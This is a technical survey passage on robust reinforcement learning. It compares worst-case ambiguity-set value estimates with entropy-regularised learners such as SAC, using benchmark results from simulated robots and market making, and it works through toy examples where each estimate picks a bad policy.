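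A Wasserstein ball limits the amount of probability that moves multiplied by how far it moves. Unlike a KL ball, it can include disasters that have zero probability under the nominal model. In one example with such a disaster, the nominal value is 57.5, and at a radius of 0.25 the worst case is −3.4 under KL and −345 under Wasserstein distance.

The resulting value is at least the worst-case value with the radius held at its maximum, and at most the average of what the learner could earn if it knew the type. If the learner keeps gathering informative data, the gap between this value and the value with full knowledge shrinks in proportion to (log t)/t after t steps.

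Ganguly and Křetínský's worked example shows a weakness of the method. A learner can sprint or crawl across a bridge. Crawling always succeeds and is worth 80. Sprinting is worth 99 if conditions are benign and −1,001 if they are not. With β = 1, the learner crawls until it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign. An ordinary learner that maximises expected return switches at the same point, since 99α − 1,001(1 − α) exceeds 80 when α is above 0.983. They note that the threshold doesn't depend on β here, because the set lowers both actions' values by the same amount.

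The set also lowers the value of crawling to −682 when the two types are equally likely, although crawling is worth 80 under either type. This value is a very loose lower bound because the set contains models that the learner's list rules out. Because the radius falls to zero once the learner is certain, the method does not protect against a later change or a type missing from the list. Protecting against either would require adding a fixed radius.

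### Learning which set is right

A learner can also use data to learn which ambiguity set describes its world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to each action, and the environment can choose any member of the set at each step, even in response to what the learner has done. For example, a household robot can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only a set of possibilities for how people behave.

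Regret here is the difference between the best return that the true hypothesis guarantees and the return the learner actually earns. With S states, A actions, T episodes and L steps in each, total regret is at most about

L√(S³AT),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√T. The previous best bound grew as the two-thirds power of T. The learner comes to earn at least about what the true set guarantees, but the choice of distribution within that set remains ambiguous however long it learns. If several hypotheses are true, the guarantee applies to the one that promises most. An arm that always pays 0.8 satisfies both "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.8", and a learner that considers both will earn about 0.8.

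The method forecasts outcomes with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the forecasts conflict with it, and prices adjust so that the bettors as a group can never gain. Because no bettor can profit forever, the forecasts come to agree with every true hypothesis. But a forecast of 0.9 for the arm that pays 0.8 also agrees with "at least 0.7", so Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever forecasts are too high. The learner then chooses policies that either have high forecast rewards or help distinguish the hypotheses, so it keeps exploring where a plain worst-case learner might stop.

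The bound is weak at realistic sample sizes. With five states, two actions and ten steps per episode, it comes to about 158√T. If the guaranteed return per episode is at most 1, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 25,000 episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows only as √T. Most other work on learning in robust MDPs assumes that the learner trains on the nominal model and already knows the shape and size of the set around it. Appel and Kosoy's learner works directly in the uncertain environment and has to find the set.

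## Tests in simulated control under changed conditions

The guarantees behind both estimates cover sets of models that may not match the changes a learner faces, so researchers also test policies directly. Most of these tests use simulated robots, because a simulator lets the tester alter the physics. The tester trains a policy in one version of the environment, freezes it, and runs it in altered versions with, for example, heavier limbs, less friction, a new obstacle, a different goal or different rewards. The tester records the average return over many episodes in each version, and usually reports the mean of these averages and the lowest of them.

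### Why the choice of changes matters

The versions a tester includes can affect which policy does better. In this made-up example, two policies control a walking robot at four body masses.

| Mass relative to training | Return of policy A | Return of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 75 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 80 |
| 1.2 | 95 | 75 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 70 |

If the tester stops at a mass of 1.2, policy A has a higher average than policy B (95 against 77) and a higher worst case (90 against 75). If the test also includes a mass of 1.4, A still has the higher average (80 against 75), but its worst case falls to 35, below B's 70.

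The kind of change matters as well as its size. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images into robot movements to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its original performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

Measured worst cases are also biased, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. If a policy has the same true return in 100 altered versions, its lowest measured average will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below that return. Random policies often have more variable returns, so they need more test episodes for a fair result. The tester could instead run only the policy's most likely action in each state, but that removes the randomness that the reward duality relies on.

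### Early tests of entropy-regularised learners

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues, 2019) added a worst-case target to a learner that already had an entropy term. This robust target applied the robust Bellman update to a small set of simulator models with different physics, taking the minimum over the models. A second, soft-robust target took the average instead. In nine simulated control tasks with altered physics, learners with either target did better than the same learners without one, so entropy regularisation alone had left room for improvement. But the robust and soft-robust learners also had extra information, because their targets used models with the same kinds of change as the tests.

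Eysenbach and Levine tested whether maximum-entropy training helps a policy handle changes it never saw in training. They trained policies to push an object to a goal on a clear table, then tested them with obstacles added. The maximum-entropy policy often steered the object around the obstacles, while an ordinary deterministic policy almost always hit them.

They also compared SAC with two adversarial methods on simulated robots, using five seeds (independent training runs) and 30 test episodes. During training, one method has an opponent that adds a disturbance to the learner's actions, and the other has an opponent that sometimes replaces the learner's action with its own. SAC was competitive with both, but only at a large temperature. This dependence is fairly good evidence that the entropy bonus itself provided the protection.

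### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues tested which kinds of change each form of entropy protects against. They compared learners that had no entropy bonus, a bonus for the entropy of actions, or a bonus for the entropy of the states visited. All learners in the same environment used the same base algorithm. For each bonus, they chose the largest weight that lowered the return in the original task by less than 5%. They trained 25 seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

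In the first environment, the learner had to cross an empty grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. After training, the researchers changed the grid in one of three ways:

- They placed a large wall in a random position. The state-entropy policies reached the goal much more often than the other two kinds.
- They scattered small obstacles evenly over the grid. Both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage.
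- They moved the goal to a random square. Action entropy helped, but state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

A policy with action entropy tends to vary its steps around a single route. These variations are enough to get past a small obstacle or find a goal near the route, but a wall can block all of them. A policy with state entropy is more likely to use several distinct routes.

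State entropy also gave a substantially higher success rate than action entropy when a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a goal and the researchers put a wall between the puck and the goal. Eysenbach and Levine got a more favourable result for action entropy on a similar pushing task, but with different obstacles and a different base algorithm. The 5% rule may also have contributed to the difference. It is a fair way to choose a weight because it uses no information about the test conditions, but it rules out the large temperatures at which Eysenbach and Levine found SAC competitive.

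The comparison does not fully isolate state entropy, because the state-entropy learners also used some action entropy to keep training stable. It also has no worst-case learner.

The benefit of state entropy depended on how many runs of the policy the learner used for each entropy estimate. With only a few runs, the advantage in the pushing task disappeared, and state entropy could do worse than action entropy. Performance in the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only that task would not notice the problem. With enough runs, a larger weight on state entropy raised the success rate with the wall in place, until the improvement levelled off.

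### Domain randomisation as a rival

Domain randomisation uses neither a worst case nor an entropy bonus. The designer picks a range for each physical quantity, such as mass or friction, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges at the start of each episode. The learner then maximises its average return:

max over π of the average of V(π, p) over random models p.

A worst-case learner would replace the average with a minimum. In the example with four masses, a learner that trained on all four equally often would prefer policy A, and a worst-case learner would prefer policy B.

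Domain randomisation needs no opponent and works with almost any learning algorithm. However, drawing models at random amounts to assuming a prior over them, which defenders of worst-case estimates reject.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared domain randomisation with adversarial methods on five simulated robots. For each robot, they varied three quantities, such as ground friction and the masses of two body parts, over an evenly spaced grid of values. Every method extended TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that has no entropy bonus. They trained each method with ten random seeds for five million steps and ran five episodes per seed in each altered version of the simulation.

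Two of the adversarial methods are RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) and M2TD3 (max–min TD3). RARL trains the policy against an opponent that disturbs the environment. In M2TD3, the critic takes the physical quantities as an input, and an opponent searches for the values of those quantities that give the lowest estimated return. The table scales scores so that ordinary TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

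| Robot | Worst case, domain randomisation | Worst case, RARL | Average, domain randomisation | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 | 0.13 | 2.31 | −1.30 |
| Hopper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.99 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Walker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.68 | −0.30 |

Domain randomisation had a higher worst-case return than RARL for three of the five robots, although it does not aim at the worst case. A sentence in the accompanying text reverses this comparison. M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return overall and a higher average return than TD3, so a well-designed worst-case method can be worth its extra complexity. Domain randomisation had the highest average return for every robot.

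Some of these differences are unreliable. On HumanoidStandup, the mean worst-case scores of M2TD3 and domain randomisation differ by only about 1, but the scores have a spread of 3.3 for M2TD3 and 4.1 for domain randomisation. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so stable that cautious values are unnecessary, which would explain why domain randomisation did as well as M2TD3 there.

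RARL's low averages may be partly due to its opponent, which acts at every step and can therefore combine disturbances that would never occur together when the physics stays fixed throughout an episode, as it did in the tests. Rectangular sets produce pessimistic value estimates for the same reason.

The amount of training also affects the ranking, and a shorter training run on Walker would have favoured domain randomisation. Ordinary TD3 and domain randomisation improved quickly at first, M2TD3 overtook them later, and RARL stabilised only near the end.

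Zouitine and colleagues also tested the method in which an opponent disturbs the learner's actions, one of the two that Eysenbach and Levine compared with SAC. This method had a lower worst-case score than ordinary TD3 on all five robots. Being competitive with it is therefore modest evidence for SAC, at least where masses and friction vary widely.

Domain randomisation and M2TD3 had a large advantage here because they could sample the whole test range during training, while ordinary TD3 trained only on the reference values. For Hopper, the listed reference torso mass is 3.53, but the test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so TD3 was never tested in the environment it had trained in.

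#### Does a wider range help?

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, varied the amount of randomisation in 18 control tasks. They trained SAC, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, which is common in robotics) and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model). They trained each with no randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range kept body mass within 15% of normal, and the widest ran from 50% to 180% of normal.

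The policies were tested in 15 environments close to the original and 15 with larger changes. All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation (training in varied environments), and none had a consistent advantage. Randomisation substantially improved SAC in two walking tasks, so SAC's entropy bonus had not made it redundant there.

Wider ranges did not always give better results, even when they covered the test conditions. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, the narrowest range worked well for all three algorithms, although the larger test changes lay outside it. A wide range gives the learner less practice with any one kind of physics and can make the task harder to learn.

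Hamed and colleagues reported transfer results only for the best of six training runs. This makes the results look better than those of a typical run, especially for algorithms whose runs vary more. They also did not test a worst-case learner, so they compared entropy-regularised learning only with other standard algorithms.

### Mild and severe changes in RobustRLlib

Chen, Hu and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions. The tasks involve walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles. Eight of the 20 methods learn online, by acting in a simulator, and 12 learn offline, from a fixed dataset of past transitions. The researchers trained with five random seeds and ran 20 episodes per condition. On most tasks, a random policy scores 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100.

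The changed conditions had four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe. Scores fell in both groups as the changes grew.

The levels are harder to interpret in some other tasks. In one robot-arm task, the mildest level reduces motor strength to 40% of normal, the next two reduce it to 20% and 10%, and the most severe doubles it. Ranking the changes by arithmetic distance from normal makes doubling count as more extreme than a cut to one tenth.

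The robust methods' lead also reflects differences unrelated to robustness. Two thirds of the standard methods learn offline, compared with 57% of the robust ones, and some robust methods start from an unusually strong base algorithm. Comparing each robust method with its own base algorithm under the same conditions is a better measure. The table gives both measures, with 95% intervals for the comparison with base algorithms.

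| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Methods in this comparison | Lead over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | +9.5 |
| Online, altered training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | +9.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | +7.6 |
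| Offline, learned generative model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | +9.8 |

The average gain across the ten methods with a matching base algorithm is about 4 points. The online gains are clearly above zero. Offline, most of the apparent lead comes from the base algorithm, perhaps because a fixed dataset contains few examples of the test conditions.

#### Where SAC fits in

The two standard online methods in *RobustRLlib* are SAC and PPO. PPO has no entropy bonus in these tests. Methods from SAC's family, which reuse old transitions, generally scored higher on the walking robots, while methods from PPO's family did better in the online maze and car-racing tasks. These differences reflect both the entropy bonus and how the algorithms use data, so they do not isolate the bonus's effect.

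SAC adjusted its temperature to meet a preset entropy target. In the car-racing task, which has three controls, the target was −3, or −1 per control. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions.) A uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 covers only about 18% of a control range from −1 to 1. SAC can meet such a target with fairly concentrated actions, so the benchmark does not test the large temperature at which Eysenbach and Levine found SAC competitive.

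The robust group also does not represent worst-case value estimation as a whole. Only one of its methods, the offline algorithm RFQI, applies the robust Bellman update over an ambiguity set as the theory describes, and the paired comparison excludes it because it has no matching base algorithm. Four of the other robust methods extend SAC and keep its entropy bonus. The robust group's lead is therefore not evidence that worst-case estimates beat entropy-regularised ones.

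#### Stated targets and actual strengths

In a further test on the one-legged Hopper robot, Chen, Hu and colleagues tried both online and offline methods under the same 22 altered conditions. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation, which is aimed at changes in physics, did best when the physics changed, but also when sensor readings or actions arrived late. A version of PPO that trains against an opponent that corrupts its observations did best when observations changed, as intended, but also when actions changed. A method's stated target was therefore only a rough guide to its strengths. These rankings may not carry over to other tasks, because the test used one robot and a few settings for each kind of change.

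Combined changes were much harder to handle than single ones. When the physics, timing and control signals all changed together, the strongest online robust method and the strongest offline one both fell to less than half their original scores. On Hopper, delays alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls over if it reacts late.

A policy can also earn a high return while breaking a safety limit. In a test with a robot arm that opens a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation succeeded about 99.6% of the time but exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode. A method that adds a penalty for uncertain safety costs had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

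### A worst-case learner in financial markets

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, tested worst-case values on market making. A market maker continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, called the spread, but can lose money if it builds up a large holding before the price moves.

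An ordinary learner and a robust learner each trained on a model of a stable market, then traded in that market and in five stressed ones. The ordinary learner maximised its expected reward, while the robust learner maximised its worst-case expected reward over a set of models around the nominal one. The table shows results for the robust settings with the highest ratio of average profit to the standard deviation of profit on validation data.

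| Simulated market | Average profit, ordinary learner | Change in average with robustness | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1,885 | −2.1% | −20.5% |
| Volatile prices | 1,899 | −2.7% | −20.1% |
| Little trading | 989 | −0.6% | −24.8% |
| Excess of buy orders | 2,644 | +0.2% | −40.2% |
| Excess of sell orders | 2,587 | −0.5% | −45.3% |
| Orders seldom filled | 429 | −10.4% | −29.2% |

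In five of the six markets, robustness greatly reduced the variation in profit and only slightly reduced the average. Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern for single decisions. Under one-sided order flow, most of the benefit came from smaller holdings. With an excess of sell orders, for example, the final holding fell from 125 to 53. When orders seldom filled, robustness reduced average profit much more.

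When the researchers instead chose the settings with the highest average profit on validation data, they got an ambiguity set of almost zero size, much as in Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio problem. The resulting policy earned about as much as the ordinary one, and in three of the six markets its profits varied more.

In tests with real data, robustness helped in heavily traded markets. In thinly traded ones, too much caution could reduce profit by limiting the number of trades.

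#### Entropy in the opponent's changes

The ambiguity set in this study is a Sinkhorn ball, a Wasserstein ball with an added entropy term. This term measures the entropy of the opponent's changes to the model, not of the learner's actions. One parameter sets the size of the ball, and another, δ, sets the weight on the entropy. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that δ affected the learner's quotes much more than the size did. They interpret the size as the amount of uncertainty the learner allows for, and δ as how cautiously it responds.

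Their formula for the worst case suggests a different reading. Let g be the reward plus the later value, and let ε̄ be the size of the ball. The learner's estimate is

max over λ of ( −λε̄ − λδ E( log E_K( exp(−g/(λδ)) ) ) ),

where the outer average is over outcomes from the nominal model and K is a distribution of altered outcomes around each of them. When ε̄ is zero, the expression is highest as λ goes to infinity, and it becomes the plain average of g under K. The opponent then has no influence, but the learner still plans for a noisier market than the nominal one. A larger δ spreads K out and so adds more noise.

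Raising δ can therefore make quotes more cautious even when the ball is close to zero in size, much as domain randomisation would. Some of the effect the researchers attribute to a more cautious response may come from the extra noise in training. Comparing the results with those of a learner trained under the same noise but without an opponent would separate the two effects.

### Access, tuning and base algorithms

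The tests differ in which learners were trained in altered environments, whether all the learners used the same base algorithm, and how directly the tests compare worst-case values with entropy.

| Test | Learners that trained on altered models | Same base algorithm | Worst case against entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Robust and soft-robust learners | Yes | Adds a worst case to an entropy-regularised learner |
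| Eysenbach and Levine | None, but two learners faced disturbed actions | No | Yes, SAC against two adversarial methods |
| Ashlag and colleagues | None | Yes, within each environment | No worst-case learner |
| Zouitine and colleagues | Domain randomisation and adversarial methods | Yes | No entropy-regularised learner |
| Hamed and colleagues | All three algorithms | No | No worst-case learner |
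| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Some robust methods | No | Indirect, with SAC as a baseline |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | None, but one learner used a worst case over models | Yes | No entropy bonus for actions |

Access to altered environments is probably the largest source of unfairness in these comparisons. A learner that has practised with heavy and light robots has information that SAC cannot get from an entropy bonus. This advantage is fair if the user will have the same access, but better results from that learner do not show that taking a minimum is better than adding entropy. A tester could separate the effect of the method from the effect of access by giving the same altered environments to every learner, or to none.

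Tuning can favour either the robust learner or the ordinary one. In the market-making study, the researchers used validation data to choose the robust learner's settings from several candidates, while the ordinary learner had no robustness settings to choose. In one robot-arm task in *RobustRLlib*, SAC with domain randomisation used a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.95, while plain SAC used 0.0003 and 0.99. Any gain in that task could come partly from these settings. For an entropy-regularised learner, the temperature is the most important setting to vary, but the large benchmarks do not vary it.

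A more informative experiment would train four versions of one algorithm: with neither feature, with an entropy bonus, with a worst-case target, and with both. All four would use the same data and the same set of altered models. The tester would choose the temperature and the size of the ambiguity set on one group of changes and report results on another. The version with both features matters because their benefits may overlap. For example, if the entropy bonus already keeps the policy away from fragile routes, a worst-case target may add little protection while still lowering the average return.

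## Situations in which each estimate picks a bad policy

A learner can perform well on average across many tasks and still fail completely on some of them. Some of these failures come from poor tuning or noisy data. Others occur even when the learner computes its estimate exactly, because the estimate ranks a bad policy first.

### A narrow path to success

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. A learner chooses a number from −1 to 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The learner then chooses again. In the good state, it earns 1 if its second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best policy is to choose a negative number first and then a number within 0.1 of zero.

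With a continuous range of actions, the soft value replaces the sum in log-sum-exp with an integral:

V = τ log ∫ exp(Q(a)/τ) da.

If a state's worthwhile actions all earn r and fill an interval of width w, its soft value is about r + τ log w. At τ = 1, the good state has a soft value of 1 + log 0.2, or −0.61, and the hopeless state has −1 + log 2, or −0.31. Discounting these by one step with γ = 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304, the values Zhang and colleagues report. The learner therefore prefers the hopeless state, even though it has the correct reward for every action.

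| Temperature | Soft value, good state | Soft value, hopeless state | Chance of choosing the hopeless state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | −0.93 | Less than one in a million |

The order reverses at τ = 0.87, where the reward difference of 2 equals τ log 10. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty does not change the order, because it subtracts τ log 2 from both values.

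SAC did worse than the exact soft policy. It draws actions from a bell-shaped distribution, whose centre settled in the middle of the wrong half of the action range, so nearly all its runs ended in the hopeless state. PPO, which had no entropy bonus, learned the correct policy.

A lower temperature makes traps less harmful but does not rule them out. At τ = 0.1, the learner would still prefer the second state if its reward were between 0.77 and 1, but it would lose at most 0.23 by that mistake. The learner would lose 2 at that temperature only if the safe actions filled less than one part in 485 million of the range.

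Safe actions can become very rare when a task has several controls. If each of four controls must stay within a tenth of its range, the safe combinations make up 1/10,000 of the action space. At τ = 0.2, entropy can then outweigh a reward difference of up to 1.84, compared with 0.92 for two controls.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer could add such a trap to any MDP with continuous actions. The designer picks a state and inserts an extra state before each of its possible next states. In the extra state, actions in one range continue to the original next state and actions in another range end the episode. By adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the final reward, the designer can give the extra state any soft value. A small added reward offsets the discounting from the extra step, so the ordinary best policy is as good as before. But the designer can make the best soft policy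 in the chosen state any distribution over actions. With such traps in every state, the best soft policy gets only as much reward as the worst policy in the original task.

The construction changes the values of next states, so it can only separate actions that lead to different next states. The theorem omits this condition. The construction also does not show how often such traps occur in real tasks.

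### SAC against PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better on three that need precise control: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC did much better on the other three: balancing a two-link arm upright (Acrobot), getting past a wall, and hopping on one leg (Hopper).

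SAC quickly learned to fly the quadrotor in a simplified version of the task, where it set only the thrust and pitch. When it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, it always failed, while PPO succeeded.

To help find out why, a second, ordinary critic was trained on SAC's data without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary critic gave high values only to a small region of actions, those that braked and steered back. PPO had learned to act this way. SAC's soft critic gave higher values to driving further off the track, because the states there allowed more random behaviour later.

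Entropy can also lead a learner out of a mediocre policy. In the wall task, the learner earns reward for getting closer to a goal behind the wall. PPO settled on moving straight towards the wall, and its actions became less varied until it stopped trying other routes, while SAC went around the wall. In Hopper, SAC leaned forward at a stage of training when the ordinary critic gave higher values to steadier poses, and this riskier pose led to higher rewards later. The vehicle, by contrast, could not easily recover once it had left the track.

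SAC and PPO also differ in how they reuse data, so a modified SAC provides better evidence about entropy. It trains both critics and compares their values for a sample of actions in each state. Where the two disagree strongly, it updates the policy using the ordinary critic. This removes the bonus for later randomness but keeps the bonus for randomness in the current state. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

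| Task | SAC, τ = 0.2 | SAC, automatic τ | SAC, adaptive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 (868) | −1,552 (637) | −1,250 (725) |
| Quadrotor | −475 (245) | −667 (233) | −248 (45) |
| Hopper | 3,484 (324) | 2,572 (901) | 3,285 (958) |

The improvement is clearest for the quadrotor. For the vehicle, it is about as large as the spread between runs. Adjusting τ automatically helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor, probably because it changes the temperature by the same amount in every state. The adaptive version roughly matched SAC on tasks where SAC already did well. The same change improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy method, on both the vehicle and the quadrotor.

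Zhang and colleagues present the adaptive version as a test of their explanation, not as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics is hard when there are many controls. Their measure of agreement, the cosine similarity between the two critics' lists of values, is also weak when all the values are large in magnitude. For example, if one critic gives two actions values of −100 and −101 and the other gives them −101 and −100, the critics rank the actions in opposite orders, but the similarity is 0.99995. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) instead estimates reward and entropy separately and constrains the entropy of the whole trajectory.

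### Random actions can make the worst outcomes worse

A soft policy can also be dangerous even when its average return is nearly optimal. A common measure of bad outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction β of runs. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature, any β and any amount M, there is an MDP in which adding an entropy term lowers the CVaR by M. The result holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

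The proof uses a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average. Suppose the safe action always pays 1, and the gamble pays 11.1 with probability 0.9 and −90 otherwise, which averages 0.99. An ordinary learner always takes the safe action, while a soft learner at τ = 0.1 takes the gamble 47.5% of the time. The soft learner's average return is only 0.005 lower than the ordinary learner's, but its average over the worst 5% of runs is about −85 instead of 1. If the loss is ten times as large and the good payoff rises to keep the gamble's average at 0.99, the soft policy stays the same, but its average over the worst 5% of runs drops to about −855.

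Policy entropy measures the variation in the learner's choices, while CVaR depends on the variation in the results. A learner faces no risk if it chooses at random between actions that all give a reward of exactly 1, but it can face a great deal of risk if it always takes the same gamble. The soft value counts only the average reward of each action, so it does not distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average.

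The ordinary value also does not reflect the spread of results. If the gamble averaged 1.01, the ordinary learner would always take it and would meet disaster in 10% of runs, compared with about 5% for the soft learner. Entropy reduces the risk here only because the soft learner sometimes picks the other action at random.

A worst case over transitions accounts for bad outcomes. CVaR is a worst case in which an opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/β. Ganguly and Křetínský show that when there are only two outcomes, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball equals a CVaR. If the ball lets the opponent raise the probability of disaster in the gamble from 0.1 to 0.2, the worst-case value is −9.12, which is also the average over the worst half of runs. A learner using that value would take the safe action.

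### Never trying the better arm

In the earlier example of two slot-machine arms, A always pays 0.5 and B could plausibly pay anything from 0.4 to 1.0. The worst-case rule chooses A, and because playing A gives no information about B, it chooses A in every later round too. If B actually pays 0.7 on average, the learner forgoes an average of 0.2 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds.

This range could come from ten earlier trials of B, of which seven paid 1 and three paid 0. If B's true chance of paying is 0.7, the lower end of its 95% range falls below 0.5 in about 62% of sets of ten trials, and a learner that uses the worst-case rule then never tries B again. A learner that uses the best estimate stops trying B if fewer than five of the ten trials paid, which happens about 5% of the time.

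Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, study the problem for customers who choose between two products after seeing all previous reviews. Each customer values a product at some number within

average rating ± √(η/n),

where n is the number of reviews and η sets the width of the range. Pessimists use the lower end. Suppose that each product starts with N₀ reviews, that N₀ is large compared with η, and that the products are similar in quality. The chance that no pessimist ever tries the better product is then at least about 1/√N₀, however pessimistic they are. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of customers. Their lower bound for customers who use the plain average has the same form, so these theorems do not show that pessimism is worse than simply following the best estimate.

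#### Optimism and separate exploration

An optimistic learner ranks the arms by the upper ends of their ranges, so it tries B. If B keeps giving a reward 70% of the time, the lower end of its range rises above 0.5 after about eleven more trials, and then even the worst-case rule selects B. If B's average instead settles at 0.4, the learner stops choosing B after about 80 more trials, having lost about 8 in total reward.

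Banihashem and colleagues prove that with a fixed degree of optimism η, optimists can still abandon the better product after some unlucky reviews. The chance of this shrinks exponentially as η grows but never reaches zero. η has to grow roughly as log T to keep the loss from growing in proportion to the number of customers T. Banihashem and colleagues also show that if only a share q of customers are optimists, the others benefit from the optimists' reviews, although the loss incurred while learning grows in proportion to 1/q. A designer could therefore use the worst-case rule in most rounds and make optimistic choices in the rest.

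The learner can also explore at random. If it tries B in 5% of rounds, it needs about 220 rounds to collect eleven more results and loses about 42 in the meantime. In this example, the loss is larger than with optimism because the learner keeps choosing A in the other 95% of rounds.

*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore, 2016) proves that optimistic methods can be arbitrarily far from the best possible learning rate in linear bandits, where actions share unknown parameters and trying one therefore gives information about others. An optimistic method avoids any action already known to be inferior, even if that action would reveal the most about the rest.

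#### Planning ahead

A worst-case learner that plans ahead can value information, but it may still refuse to gather any. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) considers a choice between a safe project that pays 1 and an ambiguous one whose true rate is 0 or 2. In a two-period version, the ambiguous project's return also includes a disturbance with an unknown mean of −0.5 or 0.5. In the final period, a worst-case learner picks this project only if it is at least 75% sure that the rate is 2. Without the ambiguity, 50% would be enough.

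In the full model, this threshold rises with aversion to ambiguity. It rises further if an expert supplies unambiguous information about the project, presumably because the learner then has less need to learn by trying it.

In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017), a person can pay to observe signals about Ellsberg's unknown urn before betting. If the person uses the worst-case rule and plans ahead consistently, the best plan can be to reject learning completely. In a related problem of testing two hypotheses, the best plan can be to stop collecting data even when a Bayesian with any one of the person's priors would continue.

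The learner in Ganguly and Křetínský's bridge example can get stuck in a similar way. Crawling succeeds under either type of conditions, so the learner can't tell from crawling which type is present. It needs to be 98.3% sure that conditions are benign before it sprints. If it starts out 90% sure, it keeps crawling unless it gets information in some other way, and it loses 19 on every crossing if conditions are benign.

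### When the data are fixed

A learner that must choose a policy from stored data cannot correct an optimistic mistake. Suppose the dataset also contains 20 arms that are each worth 0.3 and have each been tried once. At least one of them has almost certainly paid out, so its average is 1. An optimist or a learner that follows the best estimate would pick such an arm and earn 0.4 less per round than B. The worst-case rule picks A and earns only 0.2 less than B. It loses this 0.2 because it avoids poorly tested actions, and only new data could remove the loss.

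The shape of the ambiguity set can also make a cautious choice worse. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) compares sets that limit the total error across d unknown numbers with a set that limits each error separately. When total error is measured by Euclidean distance, the joint limit leads on some problems to a loss of at least order d/√n with probability at least one quarter, while separate limits do much better.

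A joint limit is more pessimistic than separate limits when a decision depends on one uncertain number rather than the sum of many. The joint limit has to be large enough to contain the total error, but the opponent can use all of it on that one number. With d = 100, the deduction for a single number is of order 10/√n under the joint limit, compared with roughly 2/√n under separate limits. In the opposite case, when errors in many probabilities affect the value at once, Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals are too pessimistic.

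### Sets that are too wide

As an ambiguity set grows, the worst cases of different actions become more alike, and small differences in immediate reward can decide the choice. The table applies Ganguly and Křetínský's formulas for the bridge to a learner that is 90% sure conditions are benign, with the radius varying independently of that belief.

| Radius | Worst-case value of sprinting | Worst-case value of crawling | Choice |
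|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 80 | Crawl |
| 0.5 | −561 | −470 | Crawl |
| 0.9 | −1,001 | −910 | Crawl |
| 1 | −1,001 | −1,020 | Sprint |

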